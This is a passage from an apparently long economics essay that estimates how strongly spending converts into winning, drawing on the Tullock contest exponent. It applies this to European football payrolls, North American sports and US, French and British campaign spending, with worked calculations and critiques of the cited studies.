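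| Payroll | Venue | Win | Draw | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the opponent's | Home | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| Twice the opponent's | Home | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Equal to the opponent's | Away | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Twice the opponent's | Away | 40% | 30% | 30% |

A club that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 51% of its matches, draws 27% and loses 22%, averaged over home and away. Over a 38-match season against rivals who all spend half as much, that comes to about 68 points, compared with 52 for a club that spends the same as its rivals. With the fixed-effects estimate of 0.300, the richer club gets about 60 points.

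Draws make the exponent r slightly ambiguous. The 1.6 conversion counts a draw as a failure to win, and turns 0.591 into an r of 0.95. Excluding draws would give the same richer club odds of 51 to 22 and an exponent of 1.2. Counting a draw as half a win would give it a success rate of 64% and an exponent of 0.85. The treatment of draws matters when comparing football with elections or lawsuits, which nearly always have a winner, but it changes r less than the treatment of productivity does.

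The same few clubs can dominate a league even if the exponent for a single match is below 1, because a long season magnifies a small edge in each match. Peeters and Szymanski report that the three most successful clubs in each of Europe's five largest leagues won 71% of the titles between 1971 and 1991, and 77% between 1992 and 2012.

The model is less accurate for the very top clubs. For the 2011 Spanish season, it predicts 81 points for Real Madrid and 77 for Barcelona, but they won 92 and 96. Apparently, either a single exponent for the whole division understates what these two clubs get for their money, or their productivity is even higher than the proxies suggest.

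### Money or the club

The three β columns treat x differently. Well-run clubs probably spend more, because their owners and managers know the money will pay off, so the "no control" column should have the full hidden-strength bias.

For the fixed-effects column, Peeters and Szymanski gave each club its own constant, so β comes only from a club's movements around its usual level. If a club's wage bill rises relative to its rivals' and its results improve, that counts as evidence about the effect of spending, but its permanent superiority doesn't. For the last column they used a technique that Olley and Pakes developed in 1996 to estimate the productivity of telecommunications firms. Their two proxies for productivity were the manager's time in the job, since clubs sack managers who do badly, and the book value of stadiums and training grounds.

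In England the two corrections give estimates of β that differ by a factor of two, and their productivity estimates show why. With fixed effects, the most productive first-division club is 1.67 times as productive as the divisional average, so at a β of 0.300 an average club would need about 5.5 times its payroll to match it. With the proxies, the best club is 1.35 times as productive as the average, which is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the payroll. It's hard to believe that management alone has the same effect as a five-fold increase in payroll.

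The more likely explanation is that the fixed effects absorb some of the effect of money. The biggest clubs outspend the rest every year, and estimating β only from year-to-year changes can't separate a permanent payroll advantage from permanently good management. In Italy, the correlation between payroll and productivity is 0.87 with fixed effects and −0.08 with the proxies, as one would expect if the club constants were picking up the effect of wages. Peeters and Szymanski warn that the fixed-effects method may understate β because it doesn't let productivity change over time.

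The fixed-effects estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for r in England's first division is about 0.13 to 0.83, and Italy's estimate is not distinguishable from zero. France's first division is the only one where controlling for productivity makes almost no difference to the estimate, and its fixed-effects measure of productivity is nearly uncorrelated with payroll (a correlation of 0.08).

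In a published discussion of the paper, the economist Catherine Thomas pointed out that clubs tend to sack a manager after a bad season, so the manager's tenure in the following year would be a better proxy for this year's productivity. She also doubted that there was a bias to remove, because clubs can't adjust payroll to a season's productivity if they set salaries before they learn it. Her argument applies to surprises within a season but not to lasting differences between clubs, which are already known when clubs set their budgets. Another discussant, Chiara Fumagalli, objected that the model leaves out effort in individual matches, for example when players save themselves for a more important game a few days later.

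The value of r for a top-division match is probably between 0.4 and 0.7 in Spain, Italy and France, and somewhat higher in England, perhaps 0.5 to 0.95. Estimates for the second division are lower in every country that has them. Peeters and Szymanski don't explain why. One possibility is that relegated clubs arrive with expensive players who did not play well enough to keep them in the top division, which would make payroll a worse guide to talent.

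### Do wages buy wins, or wins buy wages?

Winning clubs sell more tickets, collect more prize money and can pay higher wages. Carmichael, McHale and Thomas (2010), in *Maintaining Market Position*, studied this cycle in the English Premier League from 1998–99 to 2004–05, estimating one equation for how playing skill produces league points, another for how points produce revenue, and a third for how skill and performance determine wages. All the estimated relationships had the expected sign. Clubs that paid more than the going rate for their players' measured performance also tended to do better. In the raw data, the correlation between a club's wage bill and its points was 0.69.

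Carmichael and colleagues suggest that rich teams may become "ever richer", but add that this depends on the size of the effects. Peeters and Szymanski's estimates imply that the feedback exists but dies out quickly. In England, at a β of 0.591, a club that raises its payroll by 10% from an average position gains about 4.5% more points. Comparing each club with itself over time, Peeters and Szymanski find that 10% more points bring 2.6% more revenue. The extra points therefore bring about 1.2% more revenue, and if wages rise in proportion, the original 10% advantage eventually grows to about 11%. If the raw relationship between points and revenue across clubs were causal (8.4% more revenue for 10% more points), the advantage would level off at about 16%.

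Part of a season's payroll may result from that season's wins, for instance where contracts include win bonuses, which complicates the estimate of r. To address this, Peeters and Szymanski first predicted each club's payroll from the previous season's payroll and from whether the club had just been promoted or relegated, then added the unpredicted part to the match model as a separate variable. This corrects for feedback within a season but does less to correct for hidden strength, since a club that was well run last year also paid high wages last year and is probably still well run.

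An older approach uses timing. In a Granger test, an analyst checks whether past payroll helps to predict current results after accounting for past results, then repeats the check in the other direction. Hall, Szymanski and Zimbalist (2002), in *Testing Causality Between Team Performance and Payroll*, applied the test to English football and Major League Baseball, using baseball payrolls from 1980 to 2000. They found no evidence that payroll drove performance in baseball over the period as a whole, but could not reject causality from payroll to performance in English football. They suggest that the results differ because the market for players is open in football and heavily restricted in baseball.

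A Granger test only tests prediction, though, and last year's payroll may miss much of the effect because new players mostly help in the season they arrive. The football result is also a failure to reject a hypothesis, which is weaker than positive evidence for it. Forrest and Simmons compared team salaries and playing success across several sports in 2002. Peeters and Szymanski cite them for the high correlation between payroll and a season's results in football, but a correlation can't establish the direction of causation.

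Newer work has not replaced these studies. Henriques Pereira and Lang (*Transforming talent into performance*, 2025) survey the evidence on wages and success and say that Hall and colleagues documented a causal link in English football, which is a stronger claim than a Granger test supports. They also cite studies that found large and persistent differences between clubs in what they achieve with a given wage bill. Their paper is theoretical and has no new estimate of the exponent.

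Garcia-del-Barrio and Agnese use data on 557 club-seasons to regress league points on wages, squared wages (to allow for diminishing returns) and the ratio of wages to revenue. They find that clubs with a lower ratio get more points, and conclude that financial responsibility improves performance. But at a given wage bill, a lower ratio means more revenue, so the result could reflect either good management or the prize money that comes from winning.

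The most persuasive evidence on the direction of causation would come from clubs whose money doesn't depend on past success. Chelsea and Manchester City are the usual examples, since wealthy owners covered their losses. Peeters and Szymanski simulated the 2010 Premier League season with UEFA's strictest break-even rule in force, and Manchester City's expected total fell from 76 points to 57. The drop shows the effect that the estimated exponent implies for a club with a generous owner, but it doesn't test the exponent, which the simulation takes as given. Comparing clubs before and after a takeover would be a better test, although new owners don't choose clubs at random.

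### Drafts, caps and the price of talent in North America

The big North American leagues restrict how clubs acquire players. In a draft, each new player can bargain only with the club that picked him. Salary caps limit a club's total wages. Under baseball's reserve clause, which dates from 1879, a player belonged to his club for as long as he wanted to stay in the league. Peeters and Szymanski also list roster limits and the sharing of gate and broadcasting revenue. The leagues have defended all of these restraints as ways to keep competition balanced.

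These rules weaken the link between payroll and winning, partly because a cap narrows the differences in spending. The exponent r may be as high as before, but it has little effect on results when teams spend similar amounts, and it is harder to estimate. If one side in a typical American football game had 15% more payroll than the other, a full season of 272 games would give a standard error on r of about 0.9. In Peeters and Szymanski's simulations, a uniform cap of £75 million on English clubs cuts the standard deviation of season points from 17.2 to 12.5, while β stays the same.

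Drafts and reserve rules weaken the link between payroll and talent. A very good young player who can't negotiate with other clubs earns far less than he is worth, so his club can have a strong team with a modest payroll. The economist Simon Rottenberg argued in 1956 that the reserve clause would change who received the money but not which clubs ended up with the talent, because a club could still profit by selling a player to a team that valued him more. If he was right, payroll in a restricted league is a poor measure of the talent on the field, and a low payroll exponent is weak evidence about whether talent wins games.

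The baseball studies mostly find that payroll has a weak effect. *Does Money Buy Success?*, published by the Society for American Baseball Research, covers 1996 to 2005 and concludes that payrolls have only a limited influence on results. The Oakland A's won 12.6 more games a season than their payroll predicted, and the Atlanta Braves 10.3 more. For a team expected to win half of its 162 games, 12.6 extra wins would raise the odds of winning a game from even to 1.37 to 1. If the odds vary with payroll to the power 0.5, a team would need an 87% larger payroll to gain the same advantage.

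Baseball also shows less sign of the feedback loop. Davis, in *The Interaction between Baseball Attendance and Winning Percentage*, found that winning draws spectators, but that a sudden rise in attendance doesn't lead to more wins later. This suggests that extra ticket revenue buys wins less readily than it seems to in football, though clubs may instead have kept the money.

Stimel (2011), in *Dependence Relationships between On Field Performance, Wins, and Payroll*, used baseball team data from 1985 to 2009 and an algorithm that searches for direct dependencies by testing which correlations remain after controlling for the other variables. In the resulting network, winning percentage depends directly on fielding, how often batters reach base, and saves by relief pitchers. Payroll depends on winning percentage, among other things. The lack of a direct link from payroll to wins is not surprising,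 because money would have to work through better hitting and fielding. The link from wins to payroll is more informative, and is consistent with clubs paying players for past performance.

Hall and colleagues found that the correlation between payroll and performance in baseball rose significantly in the 1990s. *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about how Oakland succeeded on a small budget, described clubs underpaying for certain hitting skills. *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency* confirms that clubs had underpaid for these skills, and for longer than the book suggests, but finds that the market largely corrected this afterwards. The correlation between payroll and winning rose sharply in the same years, possibly because clubs had become better at matching pay to performance.

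Baseball's rules did not change enough to explain this. The strength exponent s stayed roughly the same, while e, which governs how well money turns into strength, rose because prices came to reflect talent more accurately. A spending exponent therefore depends on both the sport and its labour market. An estimate from a league with a restricted market will be too low for a league where clubs can bid freely for anyone.

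### Runs, points and goals

Sports analysts have a much older and better-known set of exponents, which measure strength and not money. Around 1980 the baseball writer Bill James noticed that a team's share of wins over a season is close to

runs scored² / (runs scored² + runs allowed²)

The "Pythagorean expectation" is Tullock's formula with runs scored and runs allowed as the two inputs and r = 2. It got its name because the squares reminded people of Pythagoras's theorem. Later analysts found that an exponent of about 1.83 fits baseball slightly better. For basketball, Daryl Morey's figure is 13.91, and others have used values as high as 16.5. The exponent is about 2.4 for American football and about 2 for ice hockey.

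These numbers look unrelated, but most of the variation comes from how much a typical score exceeds the luck in a game. Let m be the average score per side and s the standard deviation of the winning margin between evenly matched teams. For teams that are nearly level, the expected margin is about m times the log of the ratio of points scored to points conceded. This puts the problem in the form of the margin regression, with m as the slope, so

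r ≈ 1.6 m / s

| Sport | Typical score per side (m) | Standard deviation of margin (s) | 1.6 m/s | Exponent in common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.3 | none settled, because of draws |
| Baseball | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 to 2 |
| Ice hockey | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | about 2 |
| American football | 22 | 14 | 2.5 | about 2.4 |
| Basketball | 100 | 12 | 13 | 14 to 16.5 |

The scores and standard deviations in the table are round figures, so the calculation is only a rough check. It does correctly order the four sports that have a commonly used exponent.

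The formula also shows why low-scoring games have low exponents. If goals arrive one at a time and independently, s is the square root of 2m, and the exponent becomes 1.13 times the square root of m. A sport with four times as many goals would have twice the exponent, for the same reason that a longer series favours the stronger side. American football teams score many points, but mostly in threes and sevens, so each team scores only about four times a game, which gives an exponent of 1.13 × √4, or about 2.3. Runs in baseball come in bunches, which makes the margin more variable than separate arrivals would and lowers the exponent. In basketball, the teams alternate possession about a hundred times each, which makes their totals steadier than random arrivals would and raises the exponent.

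The mathematician Steven Miller gave the formula a firmer basis in 2007. He showed that it follows if the two teams' runs in a game are independent and have Weibull distributions with the same shape, and that the exponent is then the shape parameter, which is larger when a team's scoring varies less from game to game. (With only two rivals, Tullock's formula can come from other kinds of luck besides the inverse exponential.)

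These exponents relate winning to points scored, so they don't show how much spending affects winning. A basketball team that outscores its opponents by 5% over a season, say 105 points to 100, wins about 66% of its games. No one would expect a 5% larger wage bill to have that effect, because only teams much better than average outscore their opponents by that much.

Points scored come from the same games as the wins, so they are not really an input. The exponent describes how scores add up to results, and mostly follows from the arithmetic of the sport. Clubs can decide to spend more but can't decide to have a better goal difference, and in the Premier League data that Carmichael and colleagues used, league points have a correlation of 0.96 with goal difference and 0.69 with wages.

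The two kinds of exponent are closest in football, at about 1.3 for goals and 0.5 to 0.95 for payroll in England's first division. Dividing the payroll exponent by the goals exponent gives an e between about 0.4 and 0.7, so doubling the payroll raises the ratio of goals scored to goals conceded by roughly 30% to 65%. This calculation is crude because the two figures come from different data, but it suggests that spending more on wages brings diminishing returns in team quality.

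### Leaving games out

Even with good payroll and scoring data, researchers have to assume that both teams are trying, so Jia's basketball study left out late-season games and games with a lead of 20 points or more after three quarters.

Peeters and Szymanski had the same concern about the end of the football season, when a mid-table club that is safe from relegation may field a weaker side. They re-estimated the model without the last five or six rounds and got very similar results. This suggests that late-season effort has little effect on the football estimates, but basketball may differ because its teams play more games and have more chances to rest players.

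Dropping one-sided games is harder to defend because it biases the exponent downward. Suppose a team is six points better than its opponent and the final margin has a standard deviation of 12 points, so the stronger team wins 69% of the time. If the advantage and the variance are spread evenly over the four quarters, the stronger team leads by 20 or more after three quarters in 6.8% of games and trails by 20 or more in 0.9%. Without those games, it wins 67.6% of the time. This lowers the log-odds, and any exponent estimated from such games, by about 9%.

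The exclusion has little benefit if the outcome is simply who won. Teams rarely lose a 20-point lead in one quarter, so resting the stars rarely changes the winner. It does shrink the final margin, so the exclusion makes more sense in a study that uses margins or measures of effort during the game.

### League models that assume r = 1

Much of the theory of sports leagues doesn't use estimates. In *Contest Theory and its Applications in Sports*, Dietl, Franck and colleagues (2009) define the exponent in general terms, then set it to 1 when they extend the contest to two periods. They note that economists usually model team leagues with a Tullock contest and footraces with an all-pay auction, since a clock decides who was fastest.

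Henriques Pereira and Lang do the same in their 2025 model of a two-club league. Each club buys talent t at a constant price per unit and turns it into performance k × t, where k is the club's efficiency. Club 1's share of wins is

w1 = k1 t1 / (k1 t1 + k2 t2)

This assumes that money turns into talent one for one, so e = 1, and that performance turns into wins with a strength exponent of 1. Differences between clubs enter only through k, which acts as a standing advantage.

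Setting r = 1 is convenient because it gives a closed-form solution for each club's spending. In this model, when two profit-maximising clubs have markets of the same size, a club that becomes more efficient than its rival spends less on talent because it can win more easily without it. Each club's spending is highest when it is a quarter as efficient as its rival. These turning points depend on the functional form, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers at another exponent.

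The effect of assuming r = 1 depends on the league. In Dietl and colleagues' general solution, a club that values winning twice as much as its rival and faces the same costs spends twice as much and has odds of winning of 2^r. It wins 67% of the time at r = 1 and 59% at r = 0.5. The highest adjusted estimate for England's first division is 0.95, close enough to 1 that the assumption makes little difference there. Adjusted estimates for the top divisions of Spain, Italy and France run from 0.25 to 0.73, which would give a club with twice the payroll a success rate of 54% to 62%. In those leagues, a model with r = 1 overstates both the rich club's dominance and how much a cap on its spending would help the other clubs.

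## Elections: campaign spending, votes and seats

Elections look like an easy place to measure the exponent r because most have two serious candidates, the winner takes the whole seat, and many countries require candidates to report their spending. Most of the evidence comes from the US House of Representatives, where usable spending records begin in 1972. House members who spend more on re-election win fewer votes, which is puzzling because football clubs that spend more win more.

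### Why incumbents who spend more do worse

*The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (Jacobson 1978) analysed the House and Senate races of 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending affected the result much more than incumbents' spending did. *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (Jacobson 1990) reports the same pattern in all eight elections from 1972. Challengers who spent more received more votes, while incumbents who spent more received fewer votes and lost more often.

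Nobody takes this to mean that campaigning costs incumbents votes. They spend in response to danger, and Jacobson's figures for 38 districts in 1986 show how closely they follow their challengers:

incumbent's spending = $245,344 + 0.91 × challenger's spending

By this equation, an incumbent would spend about $245,000 against a challenger who spent nothing and about $1.06 million against one who spent $900,000. The incumbents who spend the most are therefore the ones most in danger of losing.

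The ratio of incumbent to challenger spending falls as the challenger spends more. The incumbent outspends a $100,000 challenger by 3.4 to 1, but a $900,000 challenger by only 1.2 to 1. Donors give little to challengers who look hopeless, so a lopsided ratio is a sign of a safe seat. A regression of votes on this ratio, which Tullock's formula uses, therefore makes money look more powerful than it is, whereas a regression on the incumbent's own spending makes money look useless or harmful.

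Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2016), in *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections*, found that straight lines describe the relation between money and major-party votes well in all House and Senate elections from 1980 to 2014. Because popular candidates also attract money, these lines do not measure money's effect on votes. Ferguson and colleagues try to separate the two directions of causation with a statistical model that infers an unobserved instrument from the data.

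If a dollar of spending wins more votes for a challenger than for an incumbent, a legal limit on campaign spending protects incumbents. If it wins as many for either, a limit that removes the incumbent's usual spending advantage helps challengers.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno argued in 1988 that spending by challengers and incumbents was about equally effective. They used the incumbent's spending in the previous election as an instrument, reasoning that it reflects a lasting taste for fund-raising rather than the current threat. In an ordinary regression on 236 House races from 1978, each extra $100,000 was associated with a gain of 3.3 percentage points of the vote for the challenger and 0.2 points for the incumbent. With the instrument, the estimates were 4.9 and 4.5 points.

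Jacobson replied that past spending is not a clean instrument, because it partly reflects how strong the last challenger was. He also re-ran the analysis on four other elections between 1976 and 1986, and found rough equality only in 1978. Green and Krasno had calculated that an incumbent within three points of defeat could reach a safe 60% by spending about $180,000. If that were right, few incumbents should have lost. But two-thirds of those who lost between 1978 and 1986 had spent more than that, after adjusting for inflation, and on average they fell short by less than three points.

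Jacobson preferred to use the logarithm of spending, which assumes that each doubling of a budget has the same effect. With Green and Krasno's instrument, he estimated that doubling a challenger's spending added 2.0 to 3.3 points across the five elections, and doubling an incumbent's added 1.0 to 1.6. The effect of incumbent spending was statistically significant in only two of the five. He did not fully trust these figures either, because almost anything that influences voters also influences donors, and he doubted that any set of equations of this type could separate the two.

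He therefore turned to a survey that interviewed the same voters in September 1986 and again in the last two weeks of the campaign. Of 3,808 voters, 89% did not change their minds. Challengers who spent less than $204,000 lost up to three points between the interviews, and the biggest spenders gained about nine. The incumbent's spending had no detectable effect. Comparing the two interviews removes the effect of any popularity the challenger already had in September, but the estimates could still be biased if donors can foresee who will surge in October. The sample also includes only 38 challengers' budgets.

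*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) compares House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that fixed advantages cancel out. Its estimates of the effect of challenger spending are about a tenth of those in earlier studies. If Jacobson's figures were reduced by the same proportion, doubling a budget would add only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

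If challengers raise more when they have become stronger since the last race, Levitt's method should overstate the effect of money, so this bias can't easily explain his low estimate. But the method relies on rematches, in which voters already know the challenger and some of the benefit of the first campaign's spending may carry over into the second. Both would make the change in spending look less effective than the same money spent by a newcomer.

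In *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, Gerber (1998) used instruments that affect a candidate's ability to raise money, such as personal wealth. He found that the marginal effects of spending were roughly equal for incumbents and challengers. In an average race, the incumbent's spending advantage raised their vote share by 6%, enough to decide many elections. Wealth is not a valid instrument if it also wins votes in other ways, for example because rich candidates are already well known or have a reputation for running a successful business.

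In *Campaign Spending and Incumbency*, Robert Erikson and Thomas Palfrey (1998) also found that incumbents' spending has a real effect on votes if expected votes have even a modest influence on spending. They studied House elections in the 1970s and 1980s with a system of equations for votes and spending. To identify it, they made assumptions about how the unexplained part of the vote is related to the unexplained part of each candidate's spending.

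Erikson and Palfrey's later paper, *Equilibria in Campaign Spending Games* (2000), finds that the bias is negligible in close races and gets worse as races become safer. In its model, both candidates spend more when they expect a close result. The spending rule for a Tullock contest, x = rVp(1 − p), shows why the bias varies this way. If a candidate's chance of winning, p, rises from 50% to 55%, the best level of spending falls by only 1%. If it rises from 90% to 95%, the best level falls by 47%. A small hidden advantage therefore hardly changes spending in a nearly even race, so it can't distort a regression much.

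Erikson and Palfrey compared simple regressions for close and safe House races over two decades, and the results matched the prediction. They also confirmed their theory's implication that controlling for the two candidates' total spending should make simple regressions reliable, because the total indicates how close both sides expected the race to be. An analyst using this method needs to judge closeness from facts that predate fund-raising, such as the district's past vote. Otherwise the estimate shrinks towards zero, as it does when only evenly matched lawsuits reach trial.

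### Advertising and voter contact

Television takes about 45% of a typical congressional campaign's budget, and broadcasting rules create something like an experiment on the effects of advertising. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's border. Campaigns buy advertising for a whole market, so similar neighbours can see very different numbers of advertisements for reasons that have little to do with either county.

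Using broadcasts and viewing records from the presidential campaigns of 2004 to 2012, Spenkuch and Toniatti found that the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but that the balance between the parties affected vote shares. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's advertising advantage raised its vote share by about a quarter of a percentage point, which widened its lead by about half a point. They suggest that advertising does this by changing which party's supporters vote. In a state where forecasters could otherwise predict a party's vote share to within two points, an extra quarter of a point would raise its chance of winning an even race from 50% to 55%.

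In field experiments, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments and added nine of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero in both sets.

Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable people. Contact long before the election also had an effect if researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. In a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out whom to visit. In one state, targeting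 based on these experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition.

A persuasive effect of zero in these experiments does not imply that r is zero for a whole campaign. The experiments test one more visit, call or leaflet to voters who have already heard from both sides. They are weaker evidence about unknown challengers, and a campaign can also gain by getting its existing supporters to vote. But they suggest that spending on ordinary persuasion late in a general election is unlikely to have a large return.

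### Multiparty elections with spending limits

France and Britain limit what candidates may spend, and their elections usually have more than two serious parties. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) covers all French legislative and British general elections from 1993 to 2017. Its instrument for spending is based on rules about sources of funding. When the law restricts a source, candidates who depended on it lose more money than their rivals, regardless of their chances that year.

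Spending more per voter raised a candidate's vote share in both countries, but the size of the gain depended on the party. Radical and extreme parties gained much less than mainstream ones from the same spending, and Bekkouche and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the stigma of voting for them. Tullock's formula can give an unpopular party a fixed disadvantage, but it assumes that every party has the same exponent, which is not the case here.

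An earlier French study, Bekkouche and Cagé (2018), in *The Price of a Vote*, put the cost of one extra vote at about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. These prices don't translate directly into an exponent. Suppose a candidate spends €20,000 and wins a quarter of 40,000 votes. At €6 a vote, the vote-share exponent is

r = 20,000 / (6 × 40,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.44

At €32 a vote, the exponent would be 0.08. If the candidate had spent €40,000 and the price were still €6, it would be 0.89. The same price implies a higher exponent when the campaign is more expensive, so comparing prices across countries is a poor guide to where money is more decisive.

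Spending limits narrow the gaps between candidates, as salary caps do between clubs, but they can still have a large effect on seats. In Bekkouche and Cagé's simulations, small changes in spending patterns and limits had a large impact on who won.

### From votes to seats

Most of these studies estimate how money affects a candidate's share of the vote. But candidates are competing for a seat, and the exponent for winning it is several times larger.

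Jacobson's estimate for 1986 makes a good example, because doubling the challenger's spending was worth 2.0 points that year. Take a race that would otherwise be even, where one candidate spends twice as much as the other and gets 52% of the vote. Treating the vote shares as if they were chances of winning gives

r = log(52/48) / log 2 ≈ 0.12

This is the vote-share exponent. It would be the right one if the prize were divided in proportion to votes. But the candidate with 52% of the vote gets the whole seat. If spending twice as much gives a 65% chance of the seat, the seat exponent is

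r = log(65/35) / log 2 ≈ 0.89

Both figures can describe the same race. The expected share is 52%, but the actual share depends on the national mood, the quality of the candidates, scandals and other factors that the budgets don't capture. If those factors give the vote share a standard deviation of 5 points, a candidate who expects 52% gets more than half the vote 65% of the time.

The link between the two exponents follows from the conversion for winning margins, r ≈ 1.6 b/s. Here b is the number of points gained per unit of log spending and s is the standard deviation of everything else, also in points. The vote-share exponent is about 0.04b, so

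seat exponent ≈ (40 / s) × vote-share exponent

When s, the amount by which other factors move the vote, is 5 points, the seat exponent is eight times the vote-share exponent. It would be 13 times as large if s were 3 points and four times as large if s were 10. Spending that has the same effect on voters therefore decides more seats where elections are more predictable.

A large electorate doesn't remove this uncertainty the way a long series of independent games would, because voters react to the same news and candidates.

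The table applies the formula to the American estimates, assuming that s is 5 points. A different value would change all the seat exponents except Shakhgildyan's, which comes directly from data on who won.

| Estimate | Points of vote share from doubling spending | Vote-share exponent | Seat exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson, House challengers, 1976–86 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
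| Jacobson, House incumbents, 1976–86 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Levitt, House challengers, at a tenth of Jacobson's effect | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.15 |
| Gerber, Senate, if incumbents outspend challengers by 4:1 to 2:1 | 3 to 6 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Shakhgildyan, House, 1972–2016 | not estimated | not estimated | 1.1 |

The Gerber row treats his 6% as 6 percentage points. The row is very approximate because the exponent depends on how far the average incumbent outspends the challenger.

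The last row comes from Shakhgildyan (2023), *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Contests with Uncertainty*. The model multiplies each candidate's spending by a random factor representing luck, as in the derivation of Tullock's formula, but Shakhgildyan estimates the distribution of that factor from the data instead of assuming one. *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests* (Huang and He, 2021) applies Tullock's formula to House elections, with parameters that allow the two candidates to differ.

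Incumbents in Shakhgildyan's data won 93.9% of their races and spent 2.5 times as much as the average challenger. If they had spent only as much as their challengers, the model predicts, they would have won 85%. The odds are 15.4 to 1 in the first case and 5.7 to 1 in the second, so

r = log(15.4 / 5.7) / log 2.5 ≈ 1.1

The remaining factor of 5.7 is λ, the incumbent's advantage at equal spending. It is larger than the factor of 2.7 that comes from the incumbent's higher spending. A challenger would have to outspend the incumbent nearly five to one to make the race even.

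This calculation uses one average spending ratio for races that varied widely. More seriously, it requires the luck term, which includes reputation, to be independent of spending. But challengers' budgets depend on their chances, and Jacobson's 1986 figures show that the spending ratio is most lopsided where the incumbent is safest. The estimate of 1.1 therefore probably overstates the effect of spending.

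For House races, this evidence seems to best support a seat exponent between about 0.5 and 1, which gives a candidate with twice the opponent's money a 59% to 67% chance of winning an otherwise even race. Levitt's result is the main evidence for a lower exponent, and Gerber's is the main evidence for a higher one.

### Outside spending

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American law has not limited what independent groups may spend on campaigns. This makes r harder to measure because candidates' own accounts no longer show all the spending on their side. If two candidates spend $1 million each and a group adds another $1 million for one of them, the accounts show a spending ratio of 1:1 when the real ratio is 2:1.

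Kenkel and Meisels (2023), in *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending*, note that most studies of congressional races find limited effects from this money, while studies of state races tend to find stronger ones. Their own model covers House elections from 2004 to 2020 and adds up each side's spending, weighted by how effective each type of group is. With one group on each side, the odds of winning are proportional to

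(1 + θ1 S1) / (1 + θ2 S2)

where S is spending and θ is effectiveness. This is the ratio form with an exponent of 1 and a head start of 1 for each side, so a candidate who spends nothing can still win.

The head start lowers the exponent on actual dollars. A 1% increase in S1 raises the odds by θ1S1/(1 + θ1S1) per cent, which is close to zero for a small budget and approaches 1 for a very large one. The model can therefore represent a contest in which money matters little, but it can't produce exponents above 1, such as several of the seat exponents in the table.

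Kenkel and Meisels also ask why groups spend so much if the money moves so few votes. About 45% of House candidates in contested elections since 2004 have had at least two outside groups spending on their side, although each group could have left the spending to the others. Kenkel and Meisels's initial estimates suggest that party organisations, traditional political action committees and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, compete with their allies as well as with the other side. These groups may want access to the winner or influence over what the winner does. Super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates, behave as if they care only about their candidate winning.

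If campaign spending also brings influence, the prize is worth more than the seat alone, and an analyst who infers r from the size of campaign budgets will overestimate it.

Christian Cox, an economist at Yale, estimates that Super PACs have had small effects on voting outcomes and slightly helped Republicans on average. He also finds modest effects on candidates' policy platforms and on who enters the race. Comparing only the campaigns that took place would miss the effect on entry.

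### Diminishing returns and the ratio form

Jacobson attributes the weak effect of incumbents' spending to saturation. Throughout their terms, members of Congress appear in the news, write to constituents and advertise their services, so most voters have heard their message before the campaign starts. Challengers usually begin in obscurity, and people are reluctant to vote for someone they know nothing about, so a challenger's first advertisements have more effect than further advertisements for a familiar incumbent.

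His estimates for 1978 support diminishing returns. A regression on the logarithm of spending explained 70% of the variation in the challenger's vote, compared with 57% for a regression on spending in dollars. Returns to challengers' money fell somewhat more slowly than a logarithm implies. He could not estimate the curve for incumbents because the effect of their spending was too weak.

Partisanship limits how many votes a challenger can gain by spending. In the 1986 survey, among voters who didn't support the challenger in September, the chance of switching to the challenger rose from 13% to 39% for members of the challenger's own party as the challenger's spending went from nothing to $900,000. For members of the incumbent's party, it rose only from 3% to 11%. Because the incumbent's party had about three times as many of these voters, the two groups supplied the same number of converts,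 each equal to 5.6% of all the initial non-supporters. Once a well-funded challenger has won over most of the party's own voters, further gains have to come from people who rarely switch.

If Tullock's formula, with the same exponent for both sides, applied to votes, doubling both budgets would leave vote shares unchanged. By Jacobson's estimates, it would have given the challenger an extra 0.9 to 2.2 points, depending on the year, because a given percentage increase in the challenger's spending had 1.9 to 2.9 times the effect of the same percentage increase in the incumbent's.

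A ratio form can fit this difference if it counts earlier publicity. Suppose the incumbent's input is campaign spending x plus a stock A of accumulated publicity. A 1% rise in x then raises the total by only x/(A + x)%. If challengers start with nothing, Jacobson's figures imply that incumbents begin the campaign with publicity worth 0.9 to 1.9 times their campaign budget. Consistent with this, Erikson and Palfrey (1998) found evidence that new spending becomes less effective as an incumbent gains seniority, while the effects of past spending accumulate into a long-term advantage. The true stock may be smaller, because simple regressions understate the effect of incumbents' money and overstate that of challengers' money, and Green and Krasno's instrument may not have fully corrected for this.

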